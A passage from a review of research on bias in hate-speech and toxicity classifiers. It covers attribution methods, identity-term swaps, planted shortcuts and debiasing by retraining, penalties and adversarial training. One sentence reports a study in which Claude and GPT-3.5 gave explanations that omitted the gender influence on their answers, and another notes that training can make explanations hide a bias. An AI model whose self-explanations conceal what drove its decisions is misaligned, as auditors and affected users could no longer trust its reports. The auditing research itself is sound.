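| Davidson, hate | Women | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | Muslims | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |
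| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | Women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |
| Vidgen, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Women | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The first two rows show why one score per word isn't enough. In the Founta hate classifier, "women" and "Muslims" have similar necessity, so a method based only on removing words would score them similarly. They differ in sufficiency, because a mention of Muslims is usually enough for the classifier to flag a sentence, whereas it flags sentences about women almost only when they also contain abuse.

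Low necessity can reveal the opposite problem, that a classifier reacts to angry language regardless of its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity, and it flagged 37% of harmless complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". It also flagged 72% of abusive sentences aimed at individuals, but those flags are correct because the classifier is supposed to detect any abuse.

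Across the 12 rows, the correlation between sufficiency and the share of harmless sentences flagged is about 0.95. This is partly expected, because measuring sufficiency involves putting the group's name into mostly harmless text. The correlation for SHAP is about 0.76, so SHAP also carries some of this information, but it fails in particular cases. "Muslims" had similar average SHAP values in the Founta (0.39) and Davidson (0.37) abuse classifiers, yet the Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson classifier flagged only 22%.

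The scores also depend on the replacement text. When the researchers used a mask marker instead of new words, the necessity of "women" in the Founta abuse classifier fell from 0.54 to 0.19, while its sufficiency stayed at 0.34. The pattern across classifiers was similar with both kinds of replacement, so comparisons between classifiers tested in the same way are more trustworthy than any single score.

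### Comparing highlighted words with human judgements

Another way to evaluate attributions is to compare them with the words people consider important. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) provides data for this comparison. Crowdworkers labelled 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. For each post labelled hateful or offensive, two or three crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified the label, about five per post on average.

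The researchers then took the five words with the highest LIME or attention scores for each classifier and scored their agreement with the annotators' words from 0 to 1. If the annotators also picked five words, an agreement of 0.4 means that two words match. The researchers also removed the classifier's five words and measured how far its probability for the predicted label dropped. A large drop suggests that the classifier used those words.

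The table includes versions of two models that the researchers also trained to direct attention to the words the annotators had highlighted.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement, attention | Drop, attention | Agreement, LIME | Drop, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 62.1% | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.386 | 0.308 |
| Recurrent network, trained on highlights | 62.9% | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.407 | 0.343 |
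| BERT | 69.0% | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.468 | 0.436 |
| BERT, trained on highlights | 69.8% | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.452 | 0.500 |

The most accurate model did not agree best with the annotators. More importantly, agreement could improve without the highlighted words having more influence on the model's predictions. Training the recurrent network on human highlights raised the agreement of its attention weights from 0.369 to 0.506, but removing the words it highlighted lowered the predicted probability by about as much as before (0.281, compared with 0.278).

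Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, because people don't know how the model works and wouldn't need the explanation if they did. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since an explanation can persuade people whether or not it is faithful.

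In a bias audit, an explanation can be faithful to the classifier but disagree with human judgment. If a classifier flags "My neighbour is Muslim" because of the last word, a faithful explanation highlights "Muslim". Most people would say that this word is no reason to flag the sentence, so the explanation would score badly on agreement with people. An auditor who chose the attribution method with the best agreement score might therefore choose one that hides the bias.

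HateXplain doesn't provide a direct test of this case, because annotators highlighted nothing in posts labelled normal, which are the posts where false positives occur. Some of its labels are also disputed. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a new model disagreed with the labels, and considered 335 of them problematic. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. The review covered only disagreements, so it doesn't measure how common such errors are in the whole dataset.

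Tests that remove the highlighted words are better evidence of faithfulness, but they share the weaknesses of occlusion. Jacovi and Goldberg note that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. If an explanation highlighted only "iont" in the dialect example, removing it would leave the score at 0.80. The explanation would fail the faithfulness test, even though "iont" alone is enough to get the message flagged.

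## Tests of whether explanations reveal the reliance

Testing whether attribution methods catch biased predictions requires a separate way to identify those predictions. Some researchers swap identity terms and measure how much the score changes. Others plant a cue in the training data so they know what the model has learned to use. The published conclusions appear to conflict. Wang and colleagues, who used swaps, report that explanations detect bias effectively, while a well-known study with planted cues found that explanations often fail and sometimes mislead.

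### Checking attributions against identity swaps

Wang and colleagues trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to classify comments that mention race, gender or religion. They also prompted three language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to classify the comments without further training. The comments came from Civil Comments and a dataset that Jigsaw released for a 2019 competition. Jigsaw drew the competition data from the Civil Comments archive, so similar results on the two datasets are not independent confirmation.

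The groups were Black and white people, women and men, and Christians, Muslims and Jews. The researchers left out comments with slurs or insulting names for a group, because a slur can be a good reason for a flag. They then replaced each comment's identity terms with those of the other groups and calculated its individual unfairness:

individual unfairness of x = |f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups|

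Here f is the probability of the label the model gave the original comment, and x′ is a version that names another group. Suppose a model labels a comment about Muslims toxic with a probability of 0.70, and the probabilities for the Christian and Jewish versions are 0.40 and 0.60. Their average is 0.50, so the individual unfairness is 0.20. Because the formula averages before taking the difference, opposite shifts can cancel. If the other two probabilities were 0.50 and 0.90, the unfairness would be zero, even though each swap changes the probability by 0.20. This can only happen with religion, since race and gender have two groups each.

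Most swaps changed the predicted probability only slightly. On Civil Comments, BERT's average unfairness was 3.17 points for race, 0.66 for gender and 1.27 for religion, and Qwen3-4B's was 2.55, 2.41 and 3.32. A "biased prediction" in this experiment is therefore usually a small shift in probability and only occasionally a changed decision.

### Which methods picked out the unfair predictions

The researchers tested 16 variants of common attribution methods. For each comment, they took the identity term's attribution, or the largest attribution if there were several identity terms, and measured how strongly it correlated with the comment's individual unfairness. They calculated this correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. The table shows some of the results for race on Civil Comments. "Length" and "mean" are two ways of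 reducing a word's list of numbers to a single number.

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
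| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion and most of the length-based methods did well across models and types of bias. Methods based on the mean did much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling whether a word raised or lowered the score. SHAP, a popular choice for audits, had a correlation of only 0.02 on Qwen3-4B. With about 1,000 predictions in each combination, chance alone would produce an average correlation of about that size.

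Attributions track unfairness much better for BERT than for Qwen3-4B. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in unfairness, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. Attributions can therefore help an auditor decide which of Qwen3-4B's predictions to examine first, but they are a poor guide to how unfair any one prediction is.

Wang and colleagues also had six annotators view explanations for 48 correctly classified comments about race and rate how much each explanation suggested racial bias. The ratings' correlation with individual unfairness was 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.40 for attention and 0.34 for ordinary occlusion. It was only 0.12 for length-based gradient times input, which the annotators found easiest to interpret. Nobody rated the comments for bias without an explanation, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

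### Faithfulness did not predict usefulness

Wang and colleagues tested whether the most faithful explanation method is also the best at finding bias, as a developer might expect. To measure faithfulness, they masked between 5% and 50% of the words, starting with those each method ranked highest, and recorded how far the predicted label's probability fell. A large fall is a standard sign of faithfulness.

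On BERT, the average fall was 10.68 points for mean-based integrated gradients and 4.81 for the length-based version, but the length-based version correlated more strongly with unfairness. Occlusion without signs had the highest correlation with unfairness but an average fall of only 0.79 points. Across all 15 methods tested on BERT, the correlation between a method's average fall and how well it tracked unfairness was about 0.2.

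The masking test evaluates the ranking of every word, whereas a bias audit uses only the identity term's attribution. Masking a group's name also differs from replacing it with another group's name. Ignoring the sign of attributions adds to the problem, because the test then masks words that count against the label along with words that support it, and their effects partly cancel out. An attribution must be right about the identity term to be useful, but the masking test doesn't measure that, and Wang and colleagues advise against using it to choose a method for bias audits.

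### Attributions are a poor way to choose the fairest model

A developer with several versions of a classifier could try to pick the fairest by choosing the one that gives identity terms the smallest attributions. Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven versions of each trained model and four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by the average size of these attributions on a validation set of 500 comments, or 200 for religion, and compared that ranking with one based on individual unfairness on separate test comments.

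As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the validation set. For Qwen3-4B, this ranking matched the test ranking perfectly. Some attribution methods came close to the baseline in particular cases, such as gradient length for race and religion with BERT, but none matched it consistently. The baseline had an advantage because it used the same measure as the test, but a developer who can swap the terms can use that measure too. They also note that attributions often take longer to compute.

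Debiasing may change the attributions themselves, which would make comparisons between models unreliable. In an invented example, the gradient length of identity terms ranges from 0.1 for the fairest predictions to 0.3 for the least fair in model A, and from 1 to 3 in model B. Sorting by gradient length ranks predictions by fairness within each model, but B looks ten times worse than A even if swapping identity terms changes both models' scores by the same amount.

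Differences between groups' error rates were even harder to predict. Neither attributions nor validation-set error rates ranked the models better than chance. A few hundred comments are evidently too few to predict these differences, whichever method the developer uses.

### Penalising attributions during training

Attributions can also become part of the training procedure. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for the size of the attributions given to identity terms:

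total loss = prediction loss + α × average attribution of the identity terms

A larger α makes the model depend less on these words but can reduce its accuracy. The researchers tried several values and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on the validation set. They did this separately for each fairness measure, so the best results on different measures may come from different models.

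The penalty consistently narrowed the gaps in false negative rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. Its effect on false positives was less consistent. With integrated gradients and BERT, the gap in false negative rates between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.85 points to 2.14, and average individual unfairness fell from 3.64 to 2.98, but the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.04 points to 3.34. On a site worried about removing harmless comments, the penalty could therefore make those mistakes less evenly spread between groups.

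Combining the penalty with changes to the training data reduced individual unfairness further, in some cases to 0.001 points or less. This is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report the combined models' accuracy, and a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have an unfairness of zero.

Developers can train models so that explanations understate their reliance on a cue. A penalty on attributions could have this effect by shrinking the attributions without removing the bias. To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated their detection test on BERT models trained with the penalty for race. Occlusion and most length-based methods still tracked unfairness about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially when the penalty had also used attention, and integrated gradients lost some accuracy after gradient-based penalties. These models had been trained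 to be fairer, so the result doesn't show that occlusion or gradient length would reveal bias that a developer had deliberately hidden.

### Language models as judges of bias

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased is simpler than computing attributions. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about race-related comments, using Qwen3-4B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. In one version, the judge answered yes or no when asked whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction. In another, it listed the words that had mattered most, and the researchers counted the prediction as biased if the list included an identity term. For comparison, they labelled the half of the predictions with the greatest gradient length as biased.

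| Method | Predictions called biased | Their average unfairness | Average unfairness of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient length, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The half of the predictions with the greatest gradient length contained about 98% of the total unfairness. The judges' word lists picked out slightly more than half of the predictions, but these contained only 70% to 72% of the unfairness. When Qwen3-4B gave yes-or-no answers, the predictions it called biased were much less sensitive to a swap than the rest.

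The gradient may succeed partly because it reflects the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain of a label, swapping one word usually changes the probability very little, and the gradient can be close to zero for every word. Sorting by gradient length would then separate uncertain predictions from confident ones, regardless of how much the identity term affected them. Wang and colleagues found that raw attributions worked better than normalised ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Sorting the same predictions by confidence alone would show how much the gradient adds.

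The judges also had a harder task, because they were asked about stereotypes rather than whether a swap would change the probability, and they did not see the probabilities. Still, there is other evidence that language models' explanations of their own decisions leave out bias. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes questions on which people's gender influenced the answers of Claude and GPT-3.5, but neither model's explanations mentioned it.

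An auditor can learn more from a model's stated reasons by comparing them across a swap. In Wang and Song's test, for example, swapping the group showed that a model missed hateful sentences about women that it flagged when they were about other groups, and its stated reasons suggested which standard to examine.

Informal writing may also cause problems for language-model judges. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of two people a passage supported in answer to a stereotyped question, or whether it supported neither. They then added typos or informal spellings, or removed punctuation. At a realistic level of noise, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7% to 2.1% of its verdicts and Llama 3.1 8B changed 4.3% to 12.3%. Changes from "neither" to one of the people were far more common than the reverse, by up to 120 to 1. The experiment measured bias in passages,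 not a classifier's reliance on a word, and it deliberately excluded dialect grammar. Still, the results give auditors a reason to check a judge's verdicts on text with nonstandard spelling before using that judge on posts in AAE.

### The limits of a word-swap criterion

Wang and colleagues' detection test depends on a list of identity terms, but the list need not be complete. When they computed attributions for only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, the results hardly changed. Someone still has to decide in advance that the audit should look for gender.

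The criterion also favours occlusion. If the replacement term has little effect on the score, individual unfairness and occlusion are nearly equal. For example, if "Black" adds 0.30 to a score and "white" adds 0.02, removing "Black" lowers the score by 0.30 and replacing it with "white" lowers the score by 0.28. Occlusion's strong results are therefore partly due to its similarity to the criterion. Gradient length involves no removal or replacement, so its results are better evidence that attributions can reveal reliance.

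An auditor who has a list of terms and access to the scores can measure the effect of a swap directly and has little need to estimate it from an attribution. Attributions would be more useful for comments in which a swap produces nonsense or changes the meaning, but a test based on swaps can't show whether attributions are reliable for those comments. Such a test also counts every change in probability as unfair, even when the new meaning justifies it.

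The experiment did not test dialect. The method uses the attribution of a single word in each comment, so the results don't show whether the combined attributions of many AAE features would track the effect of rewriting the message.

### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

Planting a cue avoids the circularity of the swap test, because the researchers know what the model relies on without removing or replacing words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues in two collections of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They inserted invented words into copies of existing texts, labelled each copy according to those words, and added the copies to the original dataset, enlarging it by 20%. In the simplest version, one word meant "toxic" and another "not toxic". In the second, these words determined the label only if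 a third word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label.

They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the enlarged datasets. Both models classified new texts with planted words almost perfectly, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the models trained on the enlarged data must have used the planted words. The researchers then checked whether these words had the highest attributions. The table gives the share of planted words that did in the toxicity data, counting the top word for the single-word cue and the top two for the others.

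| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
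| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, gradient length scored a near-perfect 0.99 or higher on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that length works much better than the mean. For the LSTM, however, gradient length was among the worst methods and integrated gradients was the best. LIME found single words reliably in both models but often missed one of the two words in a longer cue. An auditor who tested a method on one model, or only on single-word cues, could therefore choose a method that works poorly in another audit.

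These cues were probably easier to find than a real bias would be, because they were invented words that always determined the label. The word "gay" only makes a toxic label more likely, and the rest of the comment also affects the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier tests and uses less extreme cues. Bastings and colleagues tested only cues made of particular words. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, and an auditor looking for reliance on AAE faces a similar problem.

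### When nobody knows which cue to look for

In these text experiments, the researchers knew which words to check. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know which cue to look for. They studied only image models, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model could learn to recognise the class by that cue. They classed a model as reliant if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

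When the researchers knew the cue and it was visible, the explanations were informative. For hand X-ray models that relied on the hospital tag, the highlighted area matched the tag with a score of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method (1 means identical images). But the methods also highlighted the tag in normal models that did not use it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). A highlighted cue therefore did not prove that the model used it. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

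They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew about the possible cues. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Unaware, normal model | Unaware, reliant model | Aware, normal model | Aware, reliant model |
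|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the cues and were shown how much named concepts, such as "stripes", mattered to the model tended to reject the reliant model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know what to look for. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Unaware participants who saw highlighted pixels or named concepts gave the reliant model a 3 and the normal one a 4, which suggests less enthusiasm but not rejection. One-point differences mean little here, since aware participants who saw no explanation rated the reliant model a point higher than the normal one.

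Adebayo and colleagues are unsure whether their findings extend to other kinds of data, which would include text. Their similarity score compares pictures and has no direct equivalent for a list of words. A reader may recognise "Muslim" as a suspicious reason for a flag more easily than a pattern in an X-ray. But an identity term could be highlighted in a classifier that doesn't rely on it, just as the tag was. Wang and colleagues found that attributions tracked unfairness less well in models with little unfairness. They consider this unimportant because there is less bias to find, but an auditor doesn't know beforehand how much bias a model has. Dialect resembles the blurred background more than the tag, because it is spread across the whole message and is easy to overlook. This is only an analogy, because none of these studies planted a dialect.

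### Signs that people cannot see

Explanations might contain evidence of an unknown cue that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human reader with a second classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 image models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tried to tell which of the remaining 60 models relied on the cue. The score is its accuracy on those 60, and guessing would give 0.5.

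Heat maps made with integrated gradients gave scores of 0.72 to 0.83 on one collection of simple drawings and 0.99 to 1.00 on a collection of three-dimensional shapes. On the shapes, the second classifier succeeded even with images without the cue and outside the class associated with it. People looking at those heat maps would see no obvious sign of a problem.

This is only a partial answer to Adebayo and colleagues. The second classifier had already been given explanations from 70 models that relied on the cue it was meant to detect, so the cue was unknown only in that nobody had described it. To do the same for dialect, an auditor would need dozens of toxicity classifiers known to penalise AAE and dozens known not to, and anyone who had those would already have a working test for the bias. The images were also much simpler than comments. The experiment shows that explanations can contain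 more information than people get from them, but not how an auditor could extract it for a cue nobody has thought of.

### Finding candidate cues and then editing them

Another approach is to search for possible cues automatically and then test each one. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose patterns as short computer programs, such as a check for certain words. They kept patterns that were clearly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model edit each pattern out of a sample of texts and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed.

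On Civil Comments, the method produced ten patterns, six of which contained identity terms. Although the method was given no list of groups, those six patterns covered six of the eight that annotators had labelled, all but men and women. A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults. Removing each of the ten patterns affected both BERT and RoBERTa, but one pattern failed a stricter test on BERT in which the edit had to leave the other patterns in place.

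The editing step matters because a cue can predict the label in the data without affecting the model. In a separate task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either model. A person still has to judge the results, because one of the ten patterns in Civil Comments was derogatory language, which is often a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

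Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't handle style and topic, because a short program can't check for them. The method might find "ain't" or "iont" as separate cues, but it would not group them as parts of one dialect. Their edits can also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

### Why the optimistic and sceptical results differ

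When the cue is a known word or a visible mark, the studies mostly agree that a suitable attribution method will highlight it in a model that relies on it. They disagree about what happens when the cue is not known in advance. Wang and colleagues score only the words on their list, so a method gets full marks even if it ranks ten other words above "Muslim". Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study saw the whole explanation and had to work out which part was suspicious.

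The studies also tested different kinds of judgement. An auditor can sort one model's predictions by bias as long as the more biased ones have larger attributions. To accept or reject a whole model, the auditor must know how large an attribution is too large, and the scale can vary between models. Wang and colleagues' failure to select fair models therefore fits the sceptical results, even though the same experiments produced their most optimistic result.

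For identity terms, attributions are most useful as a way to choose which of many thousands of comments to examine with a swap test.

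## Retraining a classifier to see whether the disparity disappears

If a classifier's reliance on a cue causes a disparity, reducing that reliance should narrow the disparity. Researchers have mostly retrained classifiers to make them fairer, not to test this idea, but their results can still be evidence about the cause if they include how much abuse the retrained classifier catches. A classifier that flags fewer comments of every kind will have fewer false positives, whatever caused them.

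### Adding harmless texts that name groups

Dixon and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few harmless uses of words like "gay", so they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. They assumed that these passages were not toxic, and a check of 1,000 texts found that 99.5% were not. For each of the most imbalanced terms, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of texts containing it to the average for the whole dataset, treating short and long comments separately. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead. They trained each version ten times.

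| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between terms in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences between terms in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The first two rows sum the differences across all the terms in the template sentences. A single model tested on 51 terms could not reach a total of 74, so the figures presumably cover all ten runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the change and about 10 points away afterwards.

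The control makes this unusually good evidence about cause. Extra text from Wikipedia helped only when it contained the identity terms, so a shortage of harmless examples containing those terms caused part of the disparity. The original comments kept their labels, so biased labels can't explain the part that disappeared. But about 70% of the differences remained.

The problem has also persisted despite this remedy. Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, which develops Perspective API, yet *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that the API wrongly flagged 508 harmless sentences about gay people as hate speech, while correctly flagging 87 hateful ones. One of the harmless sentences began "Gay people are awesome".

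Adding examples about the affected group may not be the best way to reduce missed abuse either. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a small language model that detected hate poorly for 12 groups. Training it on roughly 2,000 synthetic posts about a single group improved detection considerably for some groups, including gay people, but training on posts about many groups worked better. The broader dataset was presumably also larger, which could explain some of its advantage.

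### Penalising or deleting group names

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, changed what the classifier learned from its training data without changing the data. They trained BERT on posts from Gab and added a penalty equal to α times the sum of the squared importance of 25 group names, much like the penalty Wang and colleagues later tested.

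To measure a name's importance, they replaced the words around it with alternatives from a language model and averaged how much the classifier's output changed when the name was hidden. Varying the surrounding words separates the name's own effect from its effect in one particular sentence. The classifier could therefore still learn that a name is hateful in combination with certain other words.

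They tested the classifiers on Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from their average results for 372 hateful and 1,214 other Gab posts.

| Version | False positive rate, news | Hateful Gab posts missed | False positive rate, Gab |
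|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 33.2% | 9% |
| Group names deleted | 10.2% | 39.9% | 9% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 31.0% | 9% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 30.6% | 12% |

With the strong penalty, the classifier produced fewer than half as many false positives on news articles and did not miss more hate on Gab. However, it flagged about a third more of the harmless Gab posts. An auditor who looked only at the news articles would not have seen this increase.

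A simpler experiment is to delete the names from both the training and test texts, so that the classifier can't use them. This removed more than half of the false positives on news, so those errors depended on the names. The remaining 10% must have another cause, perhaps words that often appear near the names. Deletion also made the classifier miss more hate, since some sentences are hateful only because of the group they name.

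The results were different for a classifier trained on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, with a list of ten names. Deleting the names barely changed the false positive rate on news (7.7% before, 7.5% after), but the strong penalty lowered it to 4.6%. If the penalty worked only by reducing reliance on the names, it should not have done better than removing them completely. The penalty may have changed something else in the classifier, or deletion may have caused new errors by leaving gaps in sentences. The difference could also be due to chance, because the rates typically varied by two to four points between training runs.

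Retraining can also change how much a classifier relies on other words, as it did with the Gab classifier. After the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places when words were ranked by how strongly they pushed a post towards the hate label. "Poisoned" rose 357 places, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier had learned more about hateful language. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and entered the top 20, though it has no obvious connection with hate.

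Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment, mostly using the original code. On Gab, the weak penalty lowered the false positive rate on news from 29.5% to 25.4%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. On Stormfront, the strong penalty raised the rate from 8.1% to 9.1%. Deleting the names from the Gab data again lowered the rate substantially, from 29.5% to 15.7%. The evidence that the names cause false positives on Gab is therefore stronger than the evidence that this penalty fixes them.

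### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Nobody can delete a dialect from a message, but a developer can try to stop a classifier from using it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, in which two parts of a model work against each other:

1. An encoder turns each tweet into numbers, and a classifier learns to predict abuse from those numbers.
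2. A second predictor, the adversary, learns to identify AAE from the same numbers.
3. The encoder then learns to produce numbers that still reveal abuse but leave the adversary guessing about the dialect.
4. Training alternates between the adversary and the other two parts for ten rounds.

Xia and colleagues tested the resulting classifier on AAE tweets held back from the training datasets and on 20,000 tweets from the Blodgett collection, all of which they assumed to be harmless.

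| Training data and label | Tweets tested | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | Founta, AAE | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta, abusive | Blodgett | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson, offensive | Davidson, AAE | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson, offensive | Blodgett | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on both datasets. Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the Davidson data to its test set, which contained only 49 AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled toxic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method also failed on the 20,000 Blodgett tweets. The training data is a more likely cause. If its AAE tweets resembled those in the test set, 97% of which were labelled toxic, the classifier had almost no examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

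Even the improvement on the Founta data is weak evidence about dialect. Xia and colleagues did not report false positive rates for white-aligned tweets, so the classifier may have become more lenient towards everyone. They also did not report how much abuse in AAE it missed. The adversary's accuracy at identifying AAE fell by only 2 to 10 points, so the encoder's output still contained much of the information about dialect. Using several adversaries usually removed more of this information but did not reliably reduce false positives any further. If information about dialect were the main cause of the false positives, removing more of it should have reduced them more.

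In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) applied this method and a similar one to RoBERTa, using the Founta data, and found an even clearer mismatch. Their first training set had equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets, but more of the AAE tweets were labelled abusive. Debiasing lowered the accuracy of dialect prediction from 83% to less than 35% in most cases, but the gap in false positives hardly changed. An adversary's failure to predict dialect doesn't prove that the dialect information is gone, because a newly trained predictor might recover it.

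Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix of labels in their second training set, so the classifier could not learn from it that AAE tweets were more often abusive. Before any debiasing, the disparity was still about as large as with the first set. A difference in labels between the dialects therefore can't be the only cause. Swearing could be another, because AAE tweets might still have contained more of it than white-aligned tweets with the same label.

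Debiasing did narrow the gap with this second training set, but mainly by increasing false positives for white-aligned tweets. The classifier also missed less abuse in those tweets. It treated the two groups more equally, but still flagged nearly as many harmless tweets from AAE speakers as before. The benefit disappeared when Iftimie and Zinn combined "abusive" and "hateful" into one label, which is closer to the decision a site makes when it removes both.

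### Filtering and relabelling the training data

Developers can also keep the same training method and remove examples likely to teach a classifier spurious cues. Filtering the Founta data this way weakened the associations between those cues and the toxic label, but the resulting classifiers still flagged some dialects disproportionately.

Relabelling tests more directly whether the labels contribute to the disparity. In an automatic version, software translates an AAE tweet into white-aligned English and gives the original tweet the label that a classifier assigns to the translation. Only the labels change, so a lower false positive rate after retraining would suggest that the old labels were partly responsible. But the new labels depend on the translation, so if the software softens an insult or drops a swear word that was meant to hurt someone, the retrained classifier will learn to accept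 real abuse.

### Giving AAE tweets a second check

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) adds a specialised classifier instead of trying to hide the dialect. A general BERT classifier checks every tweet first. If it flags a tweet that the Blodgett dialect model identifies as AAE, a second classifier makes the final decision. The second classifier is a version of BERT trained further on unlabelled AAE tweets and then on the labelled ones.

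The second classifier can remove flags but not add them. For a given general classifier, adding it can therefore never increase false positives for AAE or reduce missed abuse. Its usefulness depends on how much more abuse is missed for each false positive removed. The table gives error rates for AAE tweets, averaged over ten runs. Two rows use combined datasets, one for any toxic language and one for hate speech alone.

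| Training data | False positive rate, BERT | False positive rate, with second check | Abuse missed, BERT | Abuse missed, with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
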